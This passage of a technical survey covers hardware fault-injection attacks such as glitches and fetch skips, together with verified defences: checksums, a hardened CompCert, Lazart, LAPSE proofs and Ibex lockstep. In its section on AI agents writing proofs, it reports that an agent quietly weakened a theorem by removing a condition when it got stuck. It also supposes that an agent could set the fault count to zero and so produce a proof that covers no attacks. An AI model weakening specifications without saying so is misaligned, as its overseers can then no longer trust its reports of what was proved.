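- Repeating the comparison stops that attack, but another fault can make the last branch overwrite the register after the check. Adding more comparisons doesn't help.
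- A program can load a value three times and take the majority. A fault in the first load can change the value in memory, so the next two loads both read the wrong value and outvote the first.

The last case is particularly unwelcome, since a program that merely stopped when the three values differed would have been safe from this attack.

These results show what one flipped bit can do, but not how easily an attacker could flip it. Laurent and colleagues chose the bits by studying the processor's design and tested the flips only in simulation. Some of the faults work only with particular registers or values. Plin's laser attack on two tiny spots of the RP2350 suggests that an owner with enough money might still be able to flip such bits.

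Physical experiments have produced other unusual pipeline faults. In *Future Result Capture*, Boulifa, Chehab and colleagues (2026) used clock and voltage glitches on a commercial RISC-V processor and repeatedly made an instruction take the result of a later one, a fault that is neither a skip nor a replacement.

### Skipping 32 bits of code

Thumb-2 mixes 16-bit and 32-bit instructions to save memory, as do many RISC-V processors, so it is important to distinguish skipping an instruction from skipping a fixed amount of code. Alshaer and colleagues studied how faults affect such instruction sets in *Variable-Length Instruction Set* (2022). They later gave the name "fetch skip" to a fault that makes the processor skip or repeat 32 bits of code.

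Michelland (2025), in *Secure compilation with the compiler, not against*, gives an example with three RISC-V instructions:

| | First 16 bits | Second 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| First 32 bits | Add 1 to a0 | First half of a load into a0 |
| Next 32 bits | Second half of the load | Return |

If a single fault makes the processor skip the first 32 bits, it loses the addition and half of the load. It then decodes the other half as a complete 16-bit instruction that the programmer never wrote, which happens to add 1 to an unrelated register, s2.

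A fetch skip can also defeat duplication in a simpler way. In Thumb-2, copying one register to another takes only 16 bits, so both copies of `mov rx, r1` can fit in the same 32 bits. If the processor skips them, rx keeps its old contents. If rx contained 40, both additions in the earlier example would give 43 instead of 8.

### A checksum of the executed code

In *From low-level fault modeling (of a pipeline attack) to a proven hardening*, Michelland, Deleuze and Gonnord (2024) responded by adding the fetch skip itself to the fault model. Their defence divides the work between the compiler, the linker (which assembles the finished program) and a slightly extended processor.

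The compiler inserts a test before the jump that ends each basic block, a stretch of code that the processor enters only at the beginning and leaves only at the end. The linker then calculates a checksum of the block's instructions and stores it with the test. The compiler cannot calculate it because some instructions contain addresses that are not known until linking. When the program runs, the processor keeps a running checksum of the instructions it executes. The test compares the two checksums and stops the program if they differ.

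Suppose the checksum is a simple sum and a block consists of three 32-bit pieces with the values 7, 12 and 9, so the stored checksum is 28. If a fault skips the second piece, the processor's sum is 16. If the fault repeats the first piece in place of the second, the sum is 23. The test fails in both cases because neither sum matches the stored checksum.

Michelland and colleagues proved that a fetch skip anywhere in the protected code leads to a crash or a failed test by the end of the block. The protected code includes the test itself, so skipping the test doesn't help an attacker. The proof also covers several faults in one block, unless they happen to produce the correct checksum. In the invented example, two errors would have to cancel out to bring the sum back to 28.

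The team also injected these faults in an emulator. In one campaign published in the project's code repository, *Fetch Skips Hardening*, 1,722 faults hit code that the test program ran. The checksum test caught 1,543 of them, about 90%, and the other 179 crashed the program, so none went undetected. Unprotected programs often continued past the attacked block.

According to Michelland, programs protected by the checksum take about 10% longer to run and need 2.5 times the space, while the usual defences against instruction skips need about four times the time and space. Moro and colleagues measured lower overheads than that for their own method, but the checksum is still far faster because the processor calculates it during normal execution and the program runs only one extra test per block. The space advantage is much smaller because each test and its stored checksum add 8 bytes and many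 blocks contain only a few instructions.

The 10% overhead comes from a simulator. When the team repeated the simulations for publication, the overhead was lower because the unprotected programs had become slower, and the team could not easily find out why.

### What the checksum doesn't cover

Duplication works on existing chips, but the checksum needs a new processor. The proof assumes that the added circuit works correctly, so a fault in the checksum or the comparison is outside the model. The prototype also leaves the standard libraries unprotected.

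The checksum shows that the processor received the right instructions, but not that it executed them correctly. In the forwarding attack by Laurent and colleagues, all four instructions are the right ones, so the checksum would match. The fault that Boulifa and colleagues found would probably escape detection for the same reason. Catching such faults requires redundant execution, for instance on two cores in lockstep.

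Even within its fault model, the scheme guarantees only that the program behaves normally or stops. Michelland notes that this guarantee does not cover denial of service, missed deadlines or leaked data. A block that sends a secret to an output may have sent it before the test runs. Stopping is the right response for a boot ROM checking a signature, but not for a program controlling a car's brakes.

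The proof still helps against an owner with unlimited attempts. A single fetch skip in protected code has no chance of success, however often the attacker repeats it. The attacker must find a different kind of fault, or several faults that together produce the right checksum. How much harder that is depends on the chip and can't be determined from the proof. Michelland notes that fault injection also produces many very rare and very strange effects, and an owner with spare chips can keep looking for one of those.

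## Adding fault checks in a verified compiler: CompCert

Checks made of ordinary instructions run on existing chips, unlike the checksum of Michelland and colleagues, but they have to remain in the program after compilation. Compilers usually delete code that makes no difference on a working chip, such as fault checks.

### What CompCert proves

CompCert translates a large subset of C into assembly code for ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors. Its developers wrote most of it in the language of the proof assistant Coq, which they also used to prove the translation correct. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) states the theorem: if CompCert successfully compiles a program, and the program runs without undefined behaviour, the assembly code runs correctly with the same observable behaviour. Undefined behaviour means operations to which C gives no meaning,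 such as reading past the end of an array.

In *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler* (Bonneau, Boulmé and colleagues, 2023), the trace of a run consists of its calls to external functions and its accesses to volatile memory, which the compiler must carry out exactly as written. Let B(P) be the set of traces that a program P can produce. For a C program S and the resulting assembly code A, the theorem says that

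B(A) ⊆ B(S).

The two sets can differ because C sometimes leaves the order of evaluation open and the compiler picks one. The compiler can change anything that doesn't appear in the trace, including which registers and how many instructions the code uses.

Both sets contain only traces from a working processor. Let F(A) be the set of traces that A can produce when an attacker may inject a fault. The theorem does not constrain F(A), so a glitch that skips a PIN check works just as well on code from CompCert as on code from any other compiler.

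### Why compilers delete repeated tests

Suppose a programmer protects the deciding branch of VerifyPIN by writing it twice:

```
if d is not 0, go to reject
if d is not 0, go to reject
authenticated := 1
```

The processor reaches the second line only if d was 0 at the first, and d hasn't changed in between. The second test therefore never jumps, so an optimising compiler will delete it. B(A) stays the same, but F(A) now includes a run in which a single fault causes a wrong PIN to be accepted.

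According to *Compiling countermeasures against fault attacks with Tracing LLVM* (2026), optimisations preserve only the program behaviour that the language defines, and they often destroy security code. CompCert's optimisations remove repeated calculations, replace variables with constants where possible, and delete dead code. Its proof doesn't protect the second test, because the theorem holds whether or not the compiled code keeps that test.

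Verimag's *[M2 Internship] Security counter-measures in a certified optimizing compiler*, a research proposal from a laboratory in Grenoble, suggested using CompCert's notion of observable events. CompCert would have to keep a check that counted as one.

### How a running signature detects a wrong branch

Pesin, Boulmé and colleagues (2025), in *Formally verified hardening of C programs against hardware fault injection*, modified CompCert to insert the checks itself. They added two existing methods for protecting the order in which a program runs, each as a compiler pass (one step of the translation). One method protects branches within a function, and the other protects calls between functions. Their compiler can also duplicate loads from memory. The programmer marks the functions and loads to protect, and the rest of the program stays unchanged.

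The method for branches gives each block of code a number, called its signature. While the program runs, a register holds the signature of the current block. At each branch, the program works out which way to go twice. It uses the first answer to prepare a change to the register and the second to make the jump. If the two answers disagree, the register will hold the wrong signature when the program reaches the next block.

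In this example, the block that computes d has signature 1, the accepting block has 2 and the rejecting block has 4. The running signature, *sig*, starts at 1. The change to *sig* is the XOR of the old and new signatures, so it is 1 XOR 2 = 3 for accepting and 1 XOR 4 = 5 for rejecting.

```
1   if d is not 0, change := 5; otherwise change := 3
2   if d is not 0, go to line 6

    accept:
3   sig := sig XOR change
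4   if sig is not 2, stop
5   authenticated := 1, and return

    reject:
6   sig := sig XOR change
7   if sig is not 4, stop
8   return
```

Suppose the attacker enters a wrong PIN, so d is not 0. The table shows what happens if a fault makes the processor take the wrong branch at a test.

| Test that goes wrong | *change* | Block reached | *sig* on arrival | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
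| None | 5 | Reject | 4 | 4 | PIN rejected |
| Line 1 | 3 | Reject | 2 | 4 | Program stops |
| Line 2 | 5 | Accept | 4 | 2 | Program stops |
| Line 7 | 5 | Reject | 4 | 4 | Program stops on a false alarm |
| Lines 1 and 2 | 3 | Accept | 2 | 2 | Wrong PIN accepted |

The attacker needs at least two wrong branches to get in, and two can be enough. The Xbox One and RP2350 attacks showed that a patient attacker can sometimes cause two useful faults in one run.

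The program updates *sig* with XOR because this preserves any earlier error, which setting *sig* directly to the new block's number would erase. For example, if a fault makes the processor jump into this code from elsewhere while *sig* is 7, the rejecting side computes 7 XOR 5 = 2, and line 7 still stops the program. When two blocks lead to the same successor, each XORs *sig* with its own constant so that both arrive with the same signature.

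To check calls between functions, *Module IPCFC* in Chamois-CompCert's source code adds two signature values to each protected function's parameters. Code at the start of the function uses these values and the function's own identifier so that a call that reaches the wrong function can raise an alarm. The compiler will not apply this protection to a function with tail calls, which end the function by passing control to another function that does not return to it. The checks within functions have a similar restriction on jump tables, which compilers use for some `switch` statements.

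### Keeping the checks with opaque copies

Lines 1 and 2 test the same condition, so a later compiler pass could merge them. One fault would then change both the signature and the jump, and the check would miss it.

Pesin and colleagues prevent this with opaque copies. An opaque copy moves a value from one register to another, but the optimiser treats the result as unknown. The hardening pass marks the values that need copying, and a later pass inserts the copies. With an opaque copy of d between lines 1 and 2, the compiler can no longer infer that the second test must agree with the first.

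A second opaque copy follows the signature test. Without it, an ordinary compiler could deduce that *sig* is 2 after line 4 and use the constant 2 from then on, so the register would no longer carry earlier errors forward. Chamois-CompCert's *The CompCert verified compiler* (2024), the documentation for the hardened version, says this substitution would weaken the defence but not defeat it.

According to the documentation, only one of the two control-flow defences has opaque copies so far. The documentation identifies this defence as the checks between functions, but the positions it gives for the copies match the checks within functions, and the copies are also there in the proof files. The checks between functions may therefore be easier for the optimiser to damage.

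### Two theorems

The first theorem is that hardening leaves normal behaviour unchanged. Chamois-CompCert's *Module CFCproof* proves this for the checks within functions by comparing the original and hardened programs step by step. For every step of the original, the hardened program takes one or more steps and ends in a matching state. Two states match if all the original program's registers and the memory agree and the running signature equals the current block's signature. Since the states match at the start and every step preserves the match, the two programs produce the same traces, and the checks never raise a false alarm on a working chip.

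The second theorem, in Chamois-CompCert's *Module CFCsecurity*, covers a fault in which the attacker makes the processor take the wrong side of one conditional branch anywhere in a protected function. It states that the program then either raises the alarm or rejoins its normal run with the same trace. The program rejoins if both sides of the branch lead to the same place.

The proof covers every case in the table above except the last. It lets the attacker fault the added tests as well as the original branch, which is a stronger attacker model than one where the checking code is immune. The proof also requires the two sides of each branch to have different signatures. The compiler checks this after choosing the signatures, so nobody has to trust the routine that chose them.

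The alarm goes off before the wrong block runs any of its own code, so the program can't send out a secret first, as it could with the checksum.

Only two of the three defences have the second theorem:

| Defence | What it protects | Normal behaviour proved unchanged? | Proved to withstand its faults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks within functions | Conditional branches | Yes | Yes |
| Checks between functions | Function calls | Yes | Yes |
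| Duplicated loads | Data read from memory | Yes | No |

Signatures don't detect wrong data. If a fault changes d to 0 before line 1, both tests give the result for a correct PIN, and the program accepts the PIN with a valid signature. Duplicated loads are meant to catch some faults of this kind, so the lack of a second theorem for them is a gap.

### From the hardened program to machine code

The second theorem applies to RTL, one of the compiler's intermediate forms. An RTL program is a graph of simple instructions, each of which specifies the next one, and it can use any number of registers. CompCert hardens the program immediately after producing its RTL form. The pass list for Chamois-CompCert has more than 30 passes between hardening and the final assembly code.

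The first theorem carries through all of them. Each pass has a proof that it preserves fault-free behaviour, and the proofs combine into one about the final code. Suppose a later pass turns a hardened program P into Q. Its proof shows that B(Q) ⊆ B(P), but for the second theorem to carry over, something similar would have to hold for F(Q) and F(P). CompCert has no such proof. This leaves several ways for a weakness to appear:

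- An optimisation could remove or merge checks. Opaque copies are there to prevent this, but no theorem says that they always succeed.
- The compiler has to arrange the graph as a list of instructions, which means adding jumps. If a fault skips the jump at the end of the accepting block, the processor may run into whatever code comes next. RTL has no such jump, so its fault model can't include this fault. The running signature may still catch it at the next test.
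- A real chip has few registers, so the compiler moves some values to memory. If d ends up there, a fault in memory can mislead both tests.

CompCert's proof ends at a Coq description of assembly language. Users also have to trust the link between that description and the real chip, which *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* examines for possible errors.

A proof about RTL is still useful because it rules out mistakes in the design of the checks, such as a branch the programmers forgot or two blocks that share a signature. But an evaluator would need to examine the final machine code, as with any other compiler.

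### Searching for attacks with Lazart

Pesin and colleagues also tested a protected program with Lazart, the tool that found inverted-branch attacks on VerifyPIN. *A tool assisted methodology to harden programs against multi-faults injections* (Boespflug, Bouguern and colleagues, 2023) explains how Lazart works. It translates the program into LLVM's intermediate form, then adds a switch at each place where a fault could occur to turn that fault on or off. Another tool, Klee, runs the program with symbols in place of the switches' values and searches for settings that violate a chosen security property. Klee reports one example for each path through the program that leads to a successful attack.

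Boespflug and colleagues tried this on a function that compares two four-digit PINs, which differed in every digit. They then added a second test after each comparison and another at the end of the loop. Lazart found these attacks:

| Inverted branches | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original function | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With repeated tests | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

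The one-fault attack ends the loop before it has compared any digits. Repeating the tests doubles the number of faults each attack needs, because the attacker has to invert every deciding test and its copy. One of the added tests never appeared in a successful attack. It guards against treating matching digits as different, which wouldn't help someone with a wrong PIN, so the programmer could safely leave it out.

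Lazart complements the hardened CompCert's proof. It works on a program exported from BTL, a form that the compiler produces after most of its optimisations, so an optimisation that had ruined a check could show up as an attack. However, the export to LLVM is experimental and has no proof, and it targets 64-bit RISC-V processors, while the defences are mainly for 32-bit ones. Lazart also doesn't examine the instructions that the chip will run, because the compiler still has to assign registers and produce assembly code after this stage.

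The checks make the program slower. At this stage of compilation, each protected branch requires five operations (three tests, an assignment and an XOR) in addition to the opaque copies. The slowdown for a whole program depends on how often it branches and how much of it the programmer marks. It would matter much less in a boot ROM that checks one signature than in an encryption routine that runs constantly.

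### Verified counters in smart-card programs

An earlier method puts the checks into the C source code. Heydemann, Lalande and Berthomé chose this level in *Formally verified software countermeasures for control-flow integrity of smart card C code* (2019), partly because smart card evaluators review the source code and rely on a certified compiler. If the compiler added the checks, evaluators would have to review its output or certify the modified compiler.

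Their tool inserts counters between statements. Reduced to its simplest form, the result looks like this:

```
statement 1
count := count + 1
statement 2
count := count + 1
statement 3
count := count + 1
if count is not 3, stop
```

If a fault makes the processor jump over statements 2 and 3, the processor also skips the addition between them, and the test fails. A jump over statement 2 alone might not skip any additions, so the verified guarantee covers only jumps, forwards or backwards, over at least two C statements. It assumes one fault per run and does not cover changes to data.

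This fault model differs from the one Pesin and colleagues used. It covers jumps to unexpected places within a function, which their theorem about branches leaves out, but not the skip of one important statement, such as the line that counts PIN attempts. For skips of one instruction, Heydemann and colleagues recommend duplication in assembly code, as Moro and colleagues do.

Heydemann and colleagues measured the slowdown on three encryption and hashing programs (AES, SHA and Blowfish). Running times rose by 41% to 138% on an x86 processor and by 45% to 217% on an ARM processor. To reduce the slowdown, their tool can simulate jumps throughout the program, find those that threaten security and protect only the code they affect. It can also postpone the tests until the end of each loop or conditional, which adds less running time but detects faults later.

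An optimising compiler can remove counter checks written in source code. In the example above, it could determine that *count* is always 3 at the end and delete the test. A programmer who uses this method has to prevent that separately.

### Compiler defences without proofs

Most compilers that add fault checks have no proof that the checks work. *New and Upcoming Hardening Features in GCC* (Oliva, 2022) presented repeated conditional tests, hardened Boolean values and redundant control-flow checks. Geier and Auer (2023) combined several published methods against instruction skips for RISC-V processors. They add the checks to the machine instructions near the end of compilation, so fewer later passes could delete them.

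*SecSwift a Compiler Based Framework for Software Countermeasures in Cybersecurity* (2026) protects both control flow and data. In simulated fault injection, it did at least as well as nZDC, an established method, and often better, in both the share of faults detected and code size. Tracing LLVM addresses the deletion problem by giving programmers ways to tell the compiler which code it must preserve. Its developers used it to combine four defences in one PIN-checking function, but it relies mostly on LLVM's internal conventions, not on a theorem.

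In *Glitching Demystified* (2021), Spensky, Machiry and colleagues tested their compiler defences with real glitches. Their tool, GlitchResistor, repeats branch and loop tests, adds random delays and checks that sensitive variables haven't changed. It stopped every attack they tried with a glitch lasting one clock cycle. Longer glitches sometimes got through, and the most powerful attack succeeded in 0.263% of attempts in the worst case. The best-case rate was 0.00306% according to the paper's introduction, but the abstract gives a tenth of that.

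At three seconds per attempt, as in the attack on AMD's processors, an owner would take on average about 19 minutes to succeed at the highest rate, 27 hours at 0.00306%, and 11 days at the abstract's lower figure. GlitchResistor also detected most of the failed attempts, so a device could use its alarms to limit how often an attacker can try.

The experiments also suggest that load duplication is the new CompCert defence that most needs more work. Spensky and colleagues found that instructions that load or store data seemed easier to disturb, while those that only manipulate registers were exceptionally hard to glitch. The XOR operations that update a running signature only manipulate registers. Load duplication is also the only defence in the hardened CompCert without a proof that it withstands faults.

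## Proving machine code correct when instructions can be skipped: LAPSE

The hardened CompCert's proof about faults stops at an intermediate form of the program, so it does not cover the finished machine code. *LAPSE*, published in February 2026 by Averill, Buzzetti and colleagues, presents a method for writing proofs that do. The method includes faults in the definition of what machine code does, so a proof has to cover runs in which the processor skips instructions.

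Meola and Walker (2010) had already built faults into a program's meaning. *Faulty Logic* adds a statement `fault x` to a small programming language, meaning that the value of variable x may change at that point. A separate fault model limits how many changes a run can contain and what form they take. One example keeps two copies of numbers multiplied by 3. Flipping one bit changes a number by a power of 2, so the result is no longer divisible by 3 and the program can tell which copy is damaged. Two copies are therefore enough to recover from a flipped bit, as long as no fault hits the recovery code. The logic covers changed values in source code, but not skipped machine instructions.

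### A choice at every instruction

LAPSE runs in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, and builds on the tool Picinæ. Picinæ translates machine instructions into a simple intermediate language and executes them on symbols instead of particular values, so one proof covers every input. The language includes an expression for an unknown value, because some instructions leave a result undefined. LAPSE uses the same expression to represent the attacker's choice.

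The user describes the attacker with two numbers, *max_faults* and *fault_spacing*. LAPSE then adds two imaginary registers that the program itself never uses. The fault counter, FC, holds the number of faults still available, and the fault timer, FT, holds the number of instructions that have run since the last fault. A function called *inject_skips* replaces every instruction with this (slightly simplified):

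```
if fault_spacing < FT and 0 < FC and Unknown
then
    FC := FC - 1
    FT := 0
else
    FT := FT + 1
    carry out the original instruction
```

The first condition checks that enough instructions have run since the last fault, and the second that the attacker has a fault left. If both hold, the outcome depends on *Unknown*, which can be 0 or 1, so the Rocq proof must cover both values. With one value the processor skips the instruction, and with the other it executes the instruction normally.

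Suppose that the attacker has two skips, *fault_spacing* is 0 and FT starts at 1. One possible run is:

| Instruction | FC before | FT before | Can the attacker skip it? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Skip |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | No | Runs normally |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Skip |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | No | Runs normally |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | No | Runs normally |

FT must be greater than *fault_spacing*, so even with a spacing of 0 the attacker can't skip two instructions in a row. Duplicated code needs this restriction because two consecutive skips could remove both copies of an instruction.

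### Proving a comparison routine

The first case study is `CRYPTO_memcmp`, a routine from the cryptographic library OpenSSL that returns 0 if two stretches of memory are equal. It XORs the two bytes at each position, which gives 0 only if they are equal, and ORs the result into a running value, where any bit set to 1 stays 1. The routine takes the same time wherever the first difference is, so an attacker can't learn anything about the data from its timing.

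The compiled routine has 14 instructions, and the last three are:

```
      return
L4:   result := 0
      return
```

The two instructions at L4 handle inputs of length zero. If the inputs differ and a fault skips the first `return`, the processor continues to L4, sets the result to 0 and reports a match.

Averill and colleagues duplicated the instructions by hand, much as Moro and colleagues had proposed. This lengthened the routine from 14 instructions to 38 and its loop from 7 to 22. They then proved that the new routine returns 0 if and only if all the bytes agree.

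The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that holds every time the processor reaches a certain point. Here, the invariant is that after k rounds of the loop, the result is 0 exactly when the first k bytes agree. This is true at the start, when k is 0. If it is true after k rounds, the XOR and OR make it true after k + 1. When the loop ends, k equals the length of the input, so the invariant implies the theorem.

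### Why the cases multiply

An ordinary proof has to follow each path from one invariant to the next. With skips, every instruction on the path is a place where a new path can begin. On a path of n instructions, the attacker can place k skips in

n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1) / k!

ways, if consecutive skips count too. For 100 instructions, that is 100 ways to place one skip, 4,950 for two and 161,700 for three. Averill and colleagues give nᵏ as the worst-case factor by which the proof can grow. Skipped jumps also open routes that the original program doesn't have. In a small example of theirs, 4 paths between invariants become 12.

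Duplication makes these cases easy to prove. The remaining copy still runs, so the same facts hold when the path reaches the next invariant, and the steps that proved the original case also prove the new one. The user packages these steps as a tactic, a reusable proof script, which LAPSE applies to each case. The tactic fails wherever the program has a weak spot, such as the unprotected `return` above.

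The computer still has to check every case, so this saves human work more than machine work. LAPSE's *eager_step* tactic reduces memory use by finishing each path that contains a skip before exploring the next. In a quick test on the comparison routine, it reduced memory use from 4.4 to 3.6 GB. Averill and colleagues also used it to prove the routine correct for two non-consecutive skips, without changing the rest of the proof.

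The second case study is a routine from another cryptographic library, BearSSL. The routine copies a block of memory if a control value is 1 and changes nothing if it is 0. The third case study is a password checker that calls the OpenSSL routine three times.

| Routine | Skips covered | Ordinary proof | Fault-aware proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL comparison | One, or two non-consecutive | 60 lines, one hour | 60 lines, 15 minutes |
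| BearSSL conditional copy | One | 80 lines, about one hour | 90 lines, 30 minutes |
| Triple-checked password | One | 260 lines | 400 lines |

An expert wrote the first two pairs of proofs, and each pair also needed about 60 lines of definitions and supporting lemmas. The fault-aware proofs took little time because they adapt the finished ordinary ones. An intermediate user completed both password proofs in 12 hours.

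A reviewer for BAR, the workshop that published *Lapse*, asked whether duplicated code needs a proof of the whole function, or whether it might be enough to prove that each instruction is idempotent and check that each has a copy. That is a good objection to the first two case studies, and the suggested method is close to what Moro and colleagues did. In their slides for the *Lapse* talk, Averill, Buzzetti and colleagues (2026) say that this earlier work verified the replacement rules but not the tool that applies them. A LAPSE proof covers the finished machine code, so it would expose an instruction that someone forgot to duplicate, although a simple scan for missing copies could also find many such mistakes. The reviewer found the password checker more compelling because it doesn't consist entirely of duplicated instructions.

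### Three comparisons and a vote

The password checker protects itself with triple redundancy. It compares the entered password with the stored one three times and accepts if at least two comparisons report a match. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, it accepts when

A₁ + A₂ + A₃ ≤ 1.

The comparison routine can return numbers other than 0 and 1, so the machine code first changes every non-zero result to 1. Without this step, one faulty result of 6 would make the sum too large and the checker would reject the right password. In the table, 6 stands for any non-zero result.

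| Password | Faulty comparisons | Results | Sum after the change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | None | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Accept |
| Right | One | 0, 6, 0 | 1 | Accept |
| Wrong | None | 6, 6, 6 | 3 | Reject |
| Wrong | One | 6, 0, 6 | 2 | Reject |
| Wrong | Two | 0, 0, 6 | 1 | Accept |

The vote also needs protection. Its last calculation turns the sum into 1 for yes or 0 for no. If a fault skipped that calculation after a wrong password, the checker would return 3, and a program that treats any non-zero answer as yes would let the attacker in. Averill and colleagues therefore duplicated the instructions that count the votes.

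They could not duplicate the calls to the comparison routine because, on RISC-V, the register that carries a function's first argument also carries its result. A second call would treat the first call's result as a memory address. But skipping a call does little harm, because the register still holds the password's address, which is not zero. The checker therefore counts a mismatch, and the other two comparisons outvote it.

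The reviewer also worried about a skipped `return` at the end of a comparison. The processor might then continue into unrelated code and damage memory, which a later vote could not repair. The published version has two `return` instructions at every exit.

This proof was harder because the comparison routine inside the checker is otherwise unprotected, so one skip can make it return a wrong answer. The proof has to cover a fault in any of the three calls, as well as no fault, and show that a faulty call still returns to the right place. Picinæ's existing support for function calls saved about 700 lines.

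### Faults that LAPSE doesn't cover

The three theorems apply only to an attacker who can skip single instructions. LAPSE does not yet model a fault that skips several at once. Averill and colleagues suggest adding another counter that makes the processor skip a chosen number of instructions in a row, but this would multiply the number of cases again.

The case studies use only 32-bit instructions, so a fetch skip removes at most one instruction. With 16-bit instructions, a fetch skip could remove both copies of a duplicated instruction.

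LAPSE also leaves out corrupted memory, corrupted registers and changes to the program counter. If a fault could put any value in any register, each step might create several hundred new cases. For memory, Averill and colleagues propose limiting each fault to a certain number of neighbouring bytes. A program could then store copies of its data further apart than that, and a proof could show that at least one copy remains intact.

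LAPSE also leaves the processor's microarchitecture out of its model and assumes that running several instructions at once has no effect on faults. None of the three theorems would therefore apply to the attack in which Yuce and colleagues disturbed both copies of an instruction with a single glitch.

Proofs in Picinæ usually show only that a function gives the right answer if it returns, so a fault that made the function run forever would not contradict the theorem. This is acceptable for a password check but not for a program with a deadline.

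### When AI agents write the proofs

Averill and colleagues estimate that each routine takes hours of manual work, and for duplicated code, most of that goes into the ordinary proof. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to this kind of labour. AI agents greatly reduced this labour in 2026.

In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had an AI agent write an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of 32-bit RISC-V and prove properties of it in Rocq. The agent finished in 30 minutes without human help and produced 1,859 lines of Rocq. For one jump instruction, for example, it proved that the new address is correct and that no register changes except the one holding the return address. When a proof failed, Rocq showed the agent what remained to prove. The same agent ran out of time with Dafny,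 a verification tool whose automatic solver often failed without giving a reason.

The proofs do not cover the tool that translated the interpreter into C++, or the 88 lines of C++ that connect it to the outside world. Fang and Xiong checked the complete program with 265 tests and 12 hours of automatically generated inputs, and found no errors. The agent also chose which properties to prove, and nobody reviewed its choices. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that a proof checker can't detect a wrong specification.

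Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, used an AI agent to prove one step of a compiler correct in about 96 hours. Human experts had needed several months for a closely related step. When the agent got stuck, it quietly removed a condition from the theorem to make it easier to prove, and Paraskevopoulou noticed only when a later proof needed that condition.

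The closest comparison with LAPSE is a proof about the machine code of xv6, a small teaching operating system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich directed AI agents that proved its 8,725 instructions correct in 102 days (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). The Xbox One's boot ROM, by comparison, has room for about 5,000 four-byte instructions. The AI subscriptions cost under 3,000 dollars, not counting rented computers or the time of two experts, who typed 6,058 prompts. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving seL4 with AI would cost 0.9 to 1.8 million dollars. But that figure is an average price per benchmark problem multiplied by seL4's number of proof goals, so the cost of the completed xv6 proof is probably a better guide.

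Recompiling a program changes its instructions and addresses, which has always made proofs about machine code hard to maintain. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times for new versions of xv6, and each update typically took the agents 35 minutes. That speed makes a LAPSE proof much more practical to maintain for software that changes.

Writing the proofs is therefore no longer the main obstacle for small, important programs such as a boot ROM. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents were good at proofs but poor at choosing abstractions, and that changing specifications took the longest. They also found an error in the official RISC-V model that their proof relied on.

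With LAPSE, someone also has to check the fault model. An agent that set *max_faults* to 0 could produce a valid proof that doesn't cover any attacks. The user's fault model is only a few lines long, and LAPSE's definitions for simulating faults take up about 60 more. It is much harder to find out whether a real chip allows only those faults, because that requires experiments on the chip, even if proofs become easy to produce.

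AI agents have also begun to work on proofs about processors. They wrote most of the proof in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), which connects a complex processor design to its instruction set. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) directed agents in five weeks of work that ranged from application code to a RISC-V processor design sent for manufacture. To cover a glitch in the pipeline, a proof about a processor would have to include faults in its description of the circuit, as LAPSE does in its description of the machine code.

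## A gate-level proof for the OpenTitan processor

In *Fault-Resistant Partitioning of Secure CPUs for System Co-Verification against Faults*, Tollec, Hadžić and colleagues (2024) put faults into a model of a processor's circuit, including its pipeline. They analysed Ibex, a small 32-bit RISC-V processor with two matching cores. If one bit flips anywhere in those cores or in the circuit that compares them, the processor either produces the right outputs or raises an alarm. This holds for every program, however long it runs.

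Ibex is the main processor of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that provides secure boot, key management and encryption for the machine it sits in. The non-profit company lowRISC maintains the project. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, Nuvoton makes the first OpenTitan chips, which are in Chromebooks and will soon be in Google's data centres. lowRISC's *OpenTitan's Physical Security Testing Framework* explains that the designers assume the attacker has physical possession of the chip. Because the whole design is public, outsiders can look for weaknesses in the circuit as well as in the code.

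### How Ibex detects faults

lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* describes a proof that the processor matches the official RISC-V specification. Given the same inputs, Ibex and the specification produce the same memory operations in the same order forever, apart from some caveats about fetching instructions and unspecified behaviour. This goes a long way towards showing that the circuit really carries out the function *step* on which software proofs rest. A computer can check the proof in under 45 minutes. But it assumes that every gate works, so it doesn't cover a glitch.

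Ibex's main defense against faults is lockstep, in which two processor cores run the same instructions while a circuit compares their outputs. The second core, called the shadow core, receives the main core's inputs two clock cycles late. A buffer delays the main core's outputs by the same two cycles, and any mismatch raises an alarm. Because of the delay, a disturbance that reaches both cores affects them at different points in the program, so it is less likely to cause the same error in each.

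The cores share one register file, the block of 32 registers that hold the program's current values. A second copy would take up a lot of silicon, so the designers protected the registers with an error-detecting code. The simplest such code adds one bit to each value so that the total number of 1s is even. If one bit flips, the total becomes odd and a checking circuit can detect the error, but if two bits flip, the total stays even and the circuit misses it. Ibex adds seven check bits to each 32-bit register, which can detect up to three flips. Another circuit checks that each write goes to no more than one register.

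### What k-secure means

The paper's definition compares a normal run with the same run under attack. The state of the circuit at clock cycle i, written σᵢ, consists of its inputs and the contents of all its registers. An attack F is a set of faults, each with a location, a cycle and a type, as in the definition by Tan and colleagues. The state at cycle i under attack F is written σᵢ(F). The circuit's alarm outputs are A, its other outputs are O′, and d is the number of cycles by which an alarm may lag behind a wrong output.

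The circuit is k-secure if, for every n ≥ 1, every run of n + d cycles and every attack F of at most k faults,

[A(σᵢ(F)) = 0 for i = 1, …, n + d] ⟹ [O′(σᵢ(F)) = O′(σᵢ) for i = 1, …, n].

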